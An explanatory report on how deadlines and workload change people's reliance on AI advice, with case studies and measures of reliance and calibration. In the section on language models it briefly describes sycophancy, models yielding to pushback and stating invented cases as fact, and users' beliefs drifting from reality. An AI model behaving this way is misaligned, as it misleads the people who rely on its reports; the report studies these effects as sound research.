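# How pressure on human operators changes their use of AI advice, and what it does to the AI's calibration and the team's reliability

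## What over-reliance and accommodation are

Many organisations have a person review an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. For example, a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis, or a caseworker looks at a risk score. Psychologists and engineers studied such arrangements long before modern AI, first in control rooms and cockpits. They found that people sometimes follow automated advice that is wrong and sometimes reject advice that is right. Pressure from deadlines, workloads, targets and superiors can make either error more likely. It can also lead reviewers to soften or alter the output before passing it on, or to leave it out.

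Here, "operator" means the person who receives the AI assistant's output and decides or acts on it, not the company that deploys the model. Operator pressure is any deadline, workload, reward, penalty or instruction that makes one way of handling the output harder or less attractive than another.

### One call to a hotline

The child maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, takes about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). For each call, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which opens an investigation, or screen it out. In August 2016 the county began giving workers a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated by a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the arrangement in enough detail to follow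 one score through five steps.

1. The tool issues the score. Two statistical models estimate, for each child on the call, the chance of removal from the home and the chance of another call to the hotline. The software turns each estimate into a rank from 1 to 20 and shows the highest. The worker's deadline and the worker's supervisor have no route into this calculation.
2. The worker reads the score next to the caller's account and hundreds of items of administrative data on the family. Lack of time acts here. Hardly anyone can work through hundreds of items on every call, and the score takes a second to read.
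3. The worker decides, with pressures pulling both ways. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the call out, so disagreeing with the tool costs a conversation that agreeing does not. But needless investigations are costly too, which gives workers a reason to screen out calls where the child is in no danger.
4. The worker records the decision and passes the case on. The pressure at this point comes from whoever will read the record. A worker who expects questions about a high score might write up the caller's account so that it sounds more alarming than it did on the phone, or less.
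5. Outcomes return to the tool as data. Its developers trained it on the county's referral records from April 2010 to July 2014. A removal follows from an investigation, so a call that the worker screens out leaves no removal outcome of its own. If pressure changes which calls get through, it also changes which families the next model learns from.

The county later built defaults into the third step. As the county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the software preselects "screen in" for high-risk calls. It preselects "screen out" when the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven years old. Supervisors can override these defaults and regularly do. (An override is a final human decision that departs from the assistant's recommendation.)

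A software fault accidentally tested the original arrangement. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool showed workers incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They did this with little knowledge of the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, a 2023 paper, cites research in which call screeners had minimal information about how it worked, thought it unreliable and made a collaborative game of figuring it out. But conditions favoured the workers, because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones and they could check a score against the caller's account and the family's records, which a reviewer who sees only a score cannot do.

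### Following too much and too little

Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Both terms describe behaviour, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, separate over-reliance from trust, which is a state of mind. The distinction matters under pressure, because a worker may distrust a score and follow it anyway to save time. A hotline worker can also believe the tool's estimate of long-run risk and still screen the call out, perhaps because a colleague investigated the same family last month. An override counts as under-reliance only if the tool was right, and in child welfare that may not be known for years, if ever.

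Ibrahim and colleagues also describe over-reliance as typically unintentional. That description fits someone misled by a confident answer better than it fits a reviewer with forty items left at five o'clock, who may know which ones they didn't read. The definition used here covers both people.

One well-known cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes. People may also under-rely on a tool to protect their reputation. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents an economic model of a worker who has both a private judgment and an algorithm's forecast. Following the algorithm suggests to others that the worker has little skill to add, so the worker sometimes overrides it even when it is more accurate than their own judgment. The result is theoretical, and data on how people use algorithms inside firms are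 scarce, but it shows how wanting to look competent could make a team less accurate.

Automation bias is narrower than over-reliance and means using automated output in place of one's own search for evidence. It produces two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system raised no alert, as when a worker on the hotline overlooks a danger in the caller's account because the score is 4. An error of commission is acting on a wrong alert or recommendation although other available evidence contradicts it, as when a worker opens an investigation because of a score of 19 that the family's file contradicts.

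Complacency is failing to monitor a system closely enough because it has worked so far. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The crew's inaction was also an error of omission, and complacency overlaps considerably with automation bias. Complacency concerns attention over a long uneventful period, while automation bias concerns the evidence behind a particular decision.

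### Where these ideas came from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants, where engineers were replacing manual control with computers. A designer who automates everything possible leaves people mainly to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without practice and an operator who must act quickly has had no time to work out what the plant is doing.

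Bainbridge's deeper objection was that the operator's monitoring job makes little sense. Managers install the computer because it does the work better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working well. If the computer can consider more factors than a person can, and do so faster, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced terms that researchers still use for failures in how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it, often because of false alarms. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Parasuraman and Riley also defined abuse, in which designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse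 and disuse. Much of the operator pressure discussed here falls under abuse, since someone chose the queue length and who must sign off.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then measured automation bias directly in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that prompted them to respond to events. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. Across 100 events, the aid failed to prompt them six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

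Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (about 41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (about 3%). Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions (about 65%), although accurate gauges were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

The students in this experiment trusted the aid less than its record warranted, guessing that it was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable. They still made errors by following it, which is a good reason to distinguish reliance from trust. The group with the aid nevertheless did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it, because the aid prevented more errors than it introduced.

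The experiment did not vary time pressure, so it gives a baseline for automation bias but no estimate of how much a deadline adds. The participants were not professionals, though professionals have done no better in at least one similar test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which a cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire. The same pilots later wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

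### Changing the report

Misuse and disuse describe whether people follow a system. They are less useful for describing an operator who changes the system's output before passing it on. This report uses "accommodation" to mean changing what the assistant reported to fit a pressure. The term is not an established one, and it covers three practices that researchers have mostly studied separately.

Smoothing is averaging or softening output so that sharp warnings or wide uncertainty disappear. A possible example from before AI comes from medicine, where clinicians who copy readings from a monitor by hand may record less extreme values than the monitor showed. *Smoothing Effect in Vital Sign Recordings* reports evidence against this effect on wards after surgery, but leaves open that it occurs during anaesthesia, where staff may fill in the record from memory after an emergency.

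Adjusting means moving a reported value or verdict in a chosen direction. For example, if an assistant forecasts sales of 900 units and the manager's target is 1,000, a planner who enters 980 has adjusted the forecast toward the target.

Discounting is giving a report less weight than its record of accuracy warrants. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. Whether this is discounting depends on how informative the mid-range scores were. The caseworkers discarded useful information if a score of 10, for example, predicts noticeably less trouble than a 13, but otherwise they only saved time.

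The same change can also be good practice. A planner who knows of a large order that the assistant could not see should raise the forecast. A change is accommodation when pressure rather than evidence caused it, and a before-and-after record seldom shows which one did. This makes accommodation harder to study than over-reliance, which researchers can often identify if they know the right answer.

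### Two reports, two calibrations

An assistant is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it makes 100 statements at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, it is overconfident. A hotline score of 20 means that the estimated risk is in the top 5%, not that harm is certain, so the score is not a confidence in this sense.

When an operator relays an assistant's report to the final reader, the assistant's report and the operator's version each have their own calibration. Suppose an assistant makes 20 statements at 90% confidence, of which 18 are right, and 20 at 50%, of which 10 are right. The assistant is perfectly calibrated. If the operator passes on all 40 statements at 70%, that version is also perfectly calibrated, because 28 of the 40 are right. But it is less useful, because the reader can no longer tell which statements are 90%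 likely to be right and which are only 50% likely.

If the operator instead raises the doubtful statements to 90%, the reader gets 40 statements at 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, so the report is badly overconfident. If the operator lowers all 40 to 50%, the report is underconfident. The assistant's own calibration is the same in every case. An auditor who sees only the operator's version could blame the assistant for errors the operator introduced, or miss assistant errors that the operator happened to correct.

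### What language models change

Most of the early research studied aids that answered a single question with a number or an alarm. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that research on automation bias in modern AI workplaces is still limited, so some claims about chatbots are extrapolated from cockpit research. There are reasons to think this extrapolation is imperfect.

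One is fluency. Language models explain their advice in good prose, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that such explanations make the advice seem more credible. Models also state invented material in the same assured tone as facts. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up. This was an error of commission by people trained to look cases up.

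Language models will also answer almost anything. An operator who has seen one do well on contracts can't easily tell how well it does on tax, because the prose reads equally well in both. The output is also harder to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, contrast the single prediction or risk score of older systems with long text or code that often has no single correct answer. Such output can be partly right, so an operator can over-rely on one paragraph of a reply and under-rely on the next.

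For the five steps, the most important difference is that a language model responds to pushback. A hotline worker cannot lower a score from 19 to 12 by arguing with the tool, but a chatbot may give way when the user objects. Researchers call it sycophancy when the chatbot shifts towards what the user seems to believe or want, beyond what the evidence warrants. The operator's deadline or target can then affect the first step. An operator who needs a particular answer may be able to get it by asking again, without altering the report.

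The last step also changes with language models, because developers commonly train them on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which tired overseers approve plans quickly, the developer counts the approvals as success, and training favours confident summaries that are easy to skim. They have not measured this effect. On the hotline, pressure could affect the next model only slowly, through years of case records, whereas a quick click on "approve" can become training data directly.

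## How reliance and calibration are measured

To learn whether a deadline changed how someone used an AI's advice, a researcher needs to know what that person would have decided without the advice. If a doctor and an AI both call a mole harmless, the researcher can't tell from the doctor's final answer whether the AI influenced it. Most experimenters therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice and again afterward.

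### First answer, advice, final answer

Psychologists first used the judge-advisor design to study advice between people. A participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then confirms or changes the answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the use of AI advice and found that 20 collected answers in stages like this.

When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

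weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move toward it, divided by the gap between their first answer and the advice. If a planner first forecasts sales of 200 units, sees an AI forecast of 300 and settles on 260, the weight is 0.6. A weight of 0 means the planner ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first answer.

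The weight of advice also allows a more exact definition of discounting. If the planner's errors and the AI's are independent, and neither forecast runs high or low on average, the ideal weight depends on the average squared error of each. If the AI's squared error is a quarter of the planner's, the ideal weight for its forecast is 0.8, so a planner who gives it 0.6 is discounting it.

For yes-or-no answers, the simplest measure is the switch rate, the share of first answers that people change after seeing the advice. Like the weight of advice, it measures influence without regard to whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed a pair of scores:

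- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that people keep against wrong advice.

Higher scores are better for both RAIR and RSR. A low RAIR points to under-reliance on the AI, and a low RSR points to over-reliance. Both scores leave out cases where a person's first answer already matched the AI's, because nobody can tell from those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

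That exclusion can change the results considerably. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students to diagnose 21 photographs of eardrums. They diagnosed the set alone, then again with suggestions labelled as AI support. One of the researchers had made up the suggestions, and three of the 21 were wrong.

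After a wrong suggestion, participants gave a wrong final diagnosis 585 times out of 777 (75%), but many of those diagnoses had been wrong before they saw the suggestion. In the 322 cases where they started with the right diagnosis, they kept it 148 times, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 46%. The RSR comes closer than the 75% to measuring the damage the advice did, because it includes only cases where the participant was right to begin with.

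Even the RSR doesn't measure only the influence of the advice. When a participant's first diagnosis and the suggestion were both wrong, the participant still switched to the right diagnosis in 44 of 455 cases. Some people answer differently the second time they look. A comparison group that answers twice without advice would show how much of the switching happens for this reason.

A change in the assistant can push RAIR and RSR in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed similar examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that highlighted features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

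### How accuracy can mislead

An invented example shows why one number is not enough. An operator handles 100 cases without a deadline and 100 similar cases with one. In each set, the operator's first answer differs from the AI's in 60 cases. The AI is right in 40 of these, and the operator's first answer is right in the other 20. The two agree in the remaining 40 cases and are right in 34 of them. The operator never changes an answer that agrees with the AI's.

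| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice (RAIR) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Right first answers kept against wrong advice (RSR) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Answers switched | 36 of 100 | 43 of 100 |
| Final answers that match the AI's | 76 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Final answers that are right | 74 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

Under the deadline, the operator corrects four more wrong answers but gives up three more right ones, so accuracy rises by one case. Over-reliance also rises, because the operator now gives up 11 of the 20 right answers instead of 8. A manager who tracked only accuracy would miss this increase. The deadline may have done no harm if all errors are equally harmful, but it made things worse if giving up a right answer is twice as harmful as failing to correct a wrong one.

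Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together outperform either alone. In the example, the AI alone is right in 74 cases. The team is right in 74 cases without the deadline and 75 with it. By this definition, the deadline made the operator's reliance appropriate, even though the operator followed wrong advice more often.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people follow advice more often, which helps when most of the advice is right, but there was no sign that they helped people spot errors.

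### Ability and threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why an operator might accept wrong output. The operator may be unable to tell it from correct output, or may have doubts but require strong evidence before rejecting anything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI as a signal detection task, in which people look for cues that something is wrong.

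A hit here means rejecting wrong output, and a false alarm means rejecting right output. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An operator with a d′ of 0 can't tell wrong output from right. An operator with a higher c needs more evidence before rejecting output.

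Without the deadline, the operator in the example rejects 12 of the 20 wrong suggestions and 12 of the 40 right ones, which gives a d′ of 0.78 and a c of 0.14. With the deadline, the operator rejects 9 of the wrong suggestions and 8 of the right ones, so d′ falls to 0.72 and c rises to 0.48. The deadline hardly affected the operator's ability to tell good advice from bad, but it made the operator more reluctant to reject any advice. Training in how to spot errors would do little to reduce that reluctance, but making rejections quicker to record might help.

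These formulas fail when an operator catches every error or none, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This happens often in tests with few errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction that adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors. An operator who catches three errors out of three then has a hit rate of 3.5/4, or 0.875.

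The same paper gives the threshold that produces the best results on average. The operator should reject the output when the probability of the evidence if the output is wrong, divided by its probability if the output is right, reaches that threshold.

best ratio = (chance output is right ÷ chance it is wrong) × (value of keeping right output + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of catching an error + cost of a miss)

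If 95% of outputs are right, and the benefits of right decisions and the harms of wrong ones are all equal, the best ratio is 19, so the operator should reject an output only on strong evidence. The ratio falls if accepting a wrong output would be very harmful. A deadline raises it, because investigating a sound output takes time from other cases. An operator who rejects fewer outputs under a deadline may therefore be acting sensibly.

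In the example, the AI is right in two-thirds of the disagreements, so if wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting advice are equally bad, the best threshold for rejecting it is a ratio of 2. The operator's threshold was about 1.1 without the deadline and 1.4 with it. The operator therefore rejected advice too readily in both conditions, but less so under the deadline.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare ways of presenting AI help. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked without AI, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But compared with people working without AI, those who saw recommendations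 needed less evidence to say a theme was present, while those who only explored the evidence had roughly the same threshold. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their thresholds shifted just as much.

Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, which may be too strong, since a good decision-maker should adjust the threshold in response to advice. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives the best strategy for a person aided by an alarm, which is to use a lower threshold after an alert and a higher one when there is no alert. Benk and Miller averaged over both situations, so their result doesn't show how much of the shift was excessive.

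### The best possible use of the advice

RAIR and RSR both reach 100% only if the operator always knows when the AI is wrong. In many tasks, the available information isn't enough for anyone to know that. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff each time.

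They start with a baseline, the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. The distance between them is the most that combining person and AI could add. Guo and colleagues then calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to follow the AI as often as the real person did, and use this to split the person's shortfall in two:

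reliance loss = (benchmark − ideal score at the person's rate of following) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (ideal score at that rate − person's actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In the example, the baseline is 74, the AI's score on its own. If the cases contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 94. Without the deadline, the operator follows the AI in 36 of the 60 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who also followed it 36 times would score 90, so reliance loss is 20% and discrimination loss is 80%. With the deadline, the operator follows the AI 43 times, reliance loss is 15%, and discrimination loss is still 80%. Most of the loss in both conditions comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

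Guo and colleagues use "over-reliance" for following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. The ideal rate here is 40 of 60, so the operator under-relies without the deadline and over-relies with it. In the signal detection calculation, however, the operator rejected too much advice in both conditions. The results differ because Guo and colleagues' benchmark assumes perfect knowledge of when the AI is right, while the signal detection calculation takes the operator's limited ability as given. Someone who is not very good at telling good advice from bad should rely on a better AI more heavily than someone who is.

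Guo and colleagues used the framework to reinterpret some well-known results. In an earlier experiment, people answered law-school admission questions with AI help, and the experiment's designers suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers. Studies like that provide little evidence about how people and AI complement each other.

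Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often don't show when the AI is useful to clinicians. A doctor might reject a risk score but still order a helpful test because of it, and every measure described so far would count only the rejection.

### Scoring stated confidence

When an assistant reports how confident it is, two further measures apply. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts statements into groups, or bins, by their stated confidence. It then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of statements that proved right:

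ECE = sum over bins of (statements in bin ÷ all statements) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the statement was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both, and they can disagree. The 40 statements from the earlier calibration example, half made at 90% confidence and half at 50%, show how. Scoring the assistant's report separately from each version the operator might pass on gives:

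| Version | ECE | Average confidence minus share right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's report | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Operator puts all at 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Operator puts all at 90% | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.25 |
| Operator puts all at 50% | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.25 |

Smoothing everything to 70% leaves the ECE at zero, so an auditor who used only ECE would miss it. It worsens the Brier score by 0.04, because that score also measures how well the confidence levels separate strong statements from weak ones. The last two versions have identical scores even though one is overconfident and the other underconfident, so an auditor also needs the signed gap in the middle column.

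To make this comparison, an organisation has to save the assistant's original output before anyone edits it, the version the operator passed on, and the eventual outcome. The auditor must score both versions on the same statements. If an operator drops the ten hardest items and the auditor scores only the rest, the operator's version will look better than the assistant's even if the operator changed nothing else. When reports express confidence in words, the auditor must decide in advance how to convert them to probabilities, such as counting "likely" as 75%.

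Small samples also inflate measured ECE. A perfectly calibrated assistant won't get exactly 18 of every 20 answers right at 90% confidence. With two bins of 20 like these, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.07, so a difference of that size between a calm week and a busy one is weak evidence that calibration changed.

### Designing a test of pressure

A convincing test has to randomize the pressure and the correctness of the advice independently. Otherwise a researcher could mistake the effect of difficult cases for the effect of bad advice. In the eardrum study by Hedman and colleagues, participants working alone were right on 67% of the images that later came with correct suggestions but only 41% of those that later came with wrong ones, because the wrong suggestions were attached to harder images. Researchers can avoid this by preparing a correct and a wrong suggestion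 for every case and randomly choosing which one each participant sees.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine. Each person judged eight for an ordinary bonus, eight with an added penalty for wrong answers, and eight with a bonus only for right answers given within 30 seconds. The order of the conditions was random, and every set of eight contained four right AI suggestions and four wrong ones. Participants got no feedback after the practice items, so they couldn't learn during the task how reliable the AI was.

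Even this leaves few useful observations per person. People judge these reviews correctly about 55% of the time, so in each condition each participant received wrong advice after only about two correct first answers. With hundreds of participants, that is enough to estimate an average, but it is too little to score an individual.

Even fewer judgments count toward RSR when the AI is usually right. To reliably detect a fall in RSR from 60% to 45%, a researcher needs about 170 judgments per condition in which the person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong. Only 6% of judgments in the eardrum study were of that kind, so a comparable study of deadlines would need nearly 2,900 judgments per condition. Having too few trials with wrong advice is a common weakness, including in a face-matching experiment on time pressure.

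Adding more errors solves the statistical problem but makes the AI unrealistically inaccurate. The classifier that Haduong and Smith used was 86% accurate, but it was right on only half of the reviews in their sample. Participants who noticed might have trusted it less than they would at work. Recruiting more participants and showing each only a few errors avoids this but costs more.

A deadline that covers the whole task makes first answers worse, which changes the cases that count towards RAIR and RSR. RAIR might then rise only because people make careless slips that they readily correct once they see the advice. A researcher can avoid this by collecting first answers without pressure and starting the time limit when the advice appears.

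A drawback of the judge-advisor design is that it forces people to think before they see the advice, which a busy operator might never do. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. But Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy when they tested the same idea on predictions of re-arrest, in a study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

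A good test of pressure should therefore include some people who see the advice before giving any answer. Because they have no first answer, the researcher compares their accuracy after right and wrong advice with the accuracy of people who got no advice. If a deadline does more harm when people see the advice first, asking for a first answer protects them, and researchers who always ask for one will underestimate the harm.

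### Measuring reliance at work

Employers rarely know the right answer to each case when the operator decides. One solution comes from airport security, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and afterwards shows the screener that the threat was artificial. An organisation can test reliance on AI advice the same way by putting known errors into the review queue, counting how many the operator catches, and withdrawing the rest before anyone acts on them.

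An operator who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the organisation also has to check how often the operator rejects sound output. The planted errors must resemble the assistant's real mistakes, or operators will learn to spot the plants instead. Planting too many can also push the catch rate above what it would be in an ordinary queue, because an alert operator will check harder when errors are more common. If 1% of outputs are naturally wrong and planted errors raise that to 5%, the odds that a given output is sound fall from 99:1 to 19:1.

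The override rate is easier to collect but harder to interpret. If operators override 3% of recommendations, the assistant may be excellent, or the operators may be approving most recommendations without checking them. Even an override rate that matches the error rate can be misleading. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and operators override 100. If only 20 of those overrides fall on the wrong recommendations, the operators have accepted 80 wrong recommendations and rejected 80 correct ones. An independent check of a random sample, including approved recommendations, would reveal this.

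A chatbot's log must also include its earlier answers to the same question. Otherwise, an operator who kept asking until the chatbot gave the answer they wanted will seem to have agreed with it.

Review time is most useful when considered with the approval rate. A run of five-second approvals of 600-word summaries is good evidence that the operator didn't read them. Intermediate times are weaker evidence, because easy cases take less time and experienced people work faster. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received plain recommendations took 29 seconds per puzzle and people who explored the evidence took 48, with no significant difference in accuracy. Comparing similar items in busy and quiet periods is more useful. If operators approve faster and approve a larger share of items as the queue grows, and also catch fewer planted errors, pressure is a likely cause.

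Organisations often ask people how much they rely on the AI, but the answers are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, and explained about 18% of the variation between them. Satisfaction doesn't show that reliance is going well either. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on real conversations with the chatbot Claude, in which some users' beliefs, values or actions moved further from reality while they rated those conversations favourably. Pressure makes self-reports even less dependable, because someone whose job is to check the AI has an obvious reason to say they did.

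Raw agreement has the opposite problem, since it records whether operators follow the AI's advice but not whether they are right to. In the invented example, agreement rises from 76% to 83% under the deadline. That could happen because the operator judges the advice better, checks it less carefully or gets easier cases. Even so, Raees and Papangelis found that eight of the 22 experiments they reviewed reported agreement rates, usually alongside other measures.

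### The physician trials

How a study measures reliance can also determine which conclusions it supports. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical resources. Half the physicians saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half saw recommendations without these errors.

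Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice also lowered the share of cases where the physician's top diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1%. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the average gap probably understates the effect on physicians who read the wrong recommendations.

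Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, as they had planned to from the start. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's registration, describes a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information harms reasoning. A misleading note from a colleague might have done just as much damage, in which case the result has little to do with automation.

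The objection is right about the cause. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether physicians treated it differently from other advice. It also can't show how much harm the errors did, since part of the gap may come from good advice raising the other group's scores. A group without AI would make it possible to measure that harm. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) included such a group, comparing physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. But a group without AI sees no wrong information, so it can't settle the main dispute.

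A control group that reads the same wrong recommendations, presented as a human colleague's opinion, would settle what caused the drop in scores. If scores fall equally in both groups, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right about the cause. If they fall further when the text carries an AI label, the extra drop is specific to automation. The researchers should also record which other sources each physician opened, to see whether the advice replaced the physician's own search. The original result is just as worrying for patients even if a colleague's note would also have misled their doctor.

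In 2026 Qazi and colleagues reported a second trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. This time all 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained errors in three of the six cases. Half also saw a nudge, a prompt meant to influence judgment without restricting choice. It showed ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

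Both groups in this trial had the same wrong recommendations available, so removing misinformation can't explain the improvement. Vigilance may not explain much of it either, because the traffic light added the opinions of three more models, and a physician could have done better just by following it. A third group that saw only ChatGPT's general accuracy would show whether a reminder is enough. Separate scores for cases with right and wrong recommendations would show whether physicians rejected more errors or accepted more good advice.

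## How time pressure changes the use of AI advice

People often follow an AI's advice more when they are short of time, but experiments have had mixed results on whether they also accept more of its errors. One reason is that some researchers limited how long people could look at the evidence, some limited how long they could consult the AI, and others limited the time for the whole decision.

### Why a deadline might increase reliance

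An operator in a hurry gathers less evidence, so the AI's answer makes up more of what they know. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, describe research by Rieger and Manzey in which people examined medical X-rays with help from an automated aid and searched the images less when they had less time.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) points to anchoring, people's tendency to keep their judgments close to the first information they receive. Moving away from an anchor takes effort, and people in a hurry may stop too soon. An AI's answer can act as an anchor if the operator sees it first. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, extra time weakened this effect. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study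 of price judgments in which time pressure did not significantly affect anchoring.

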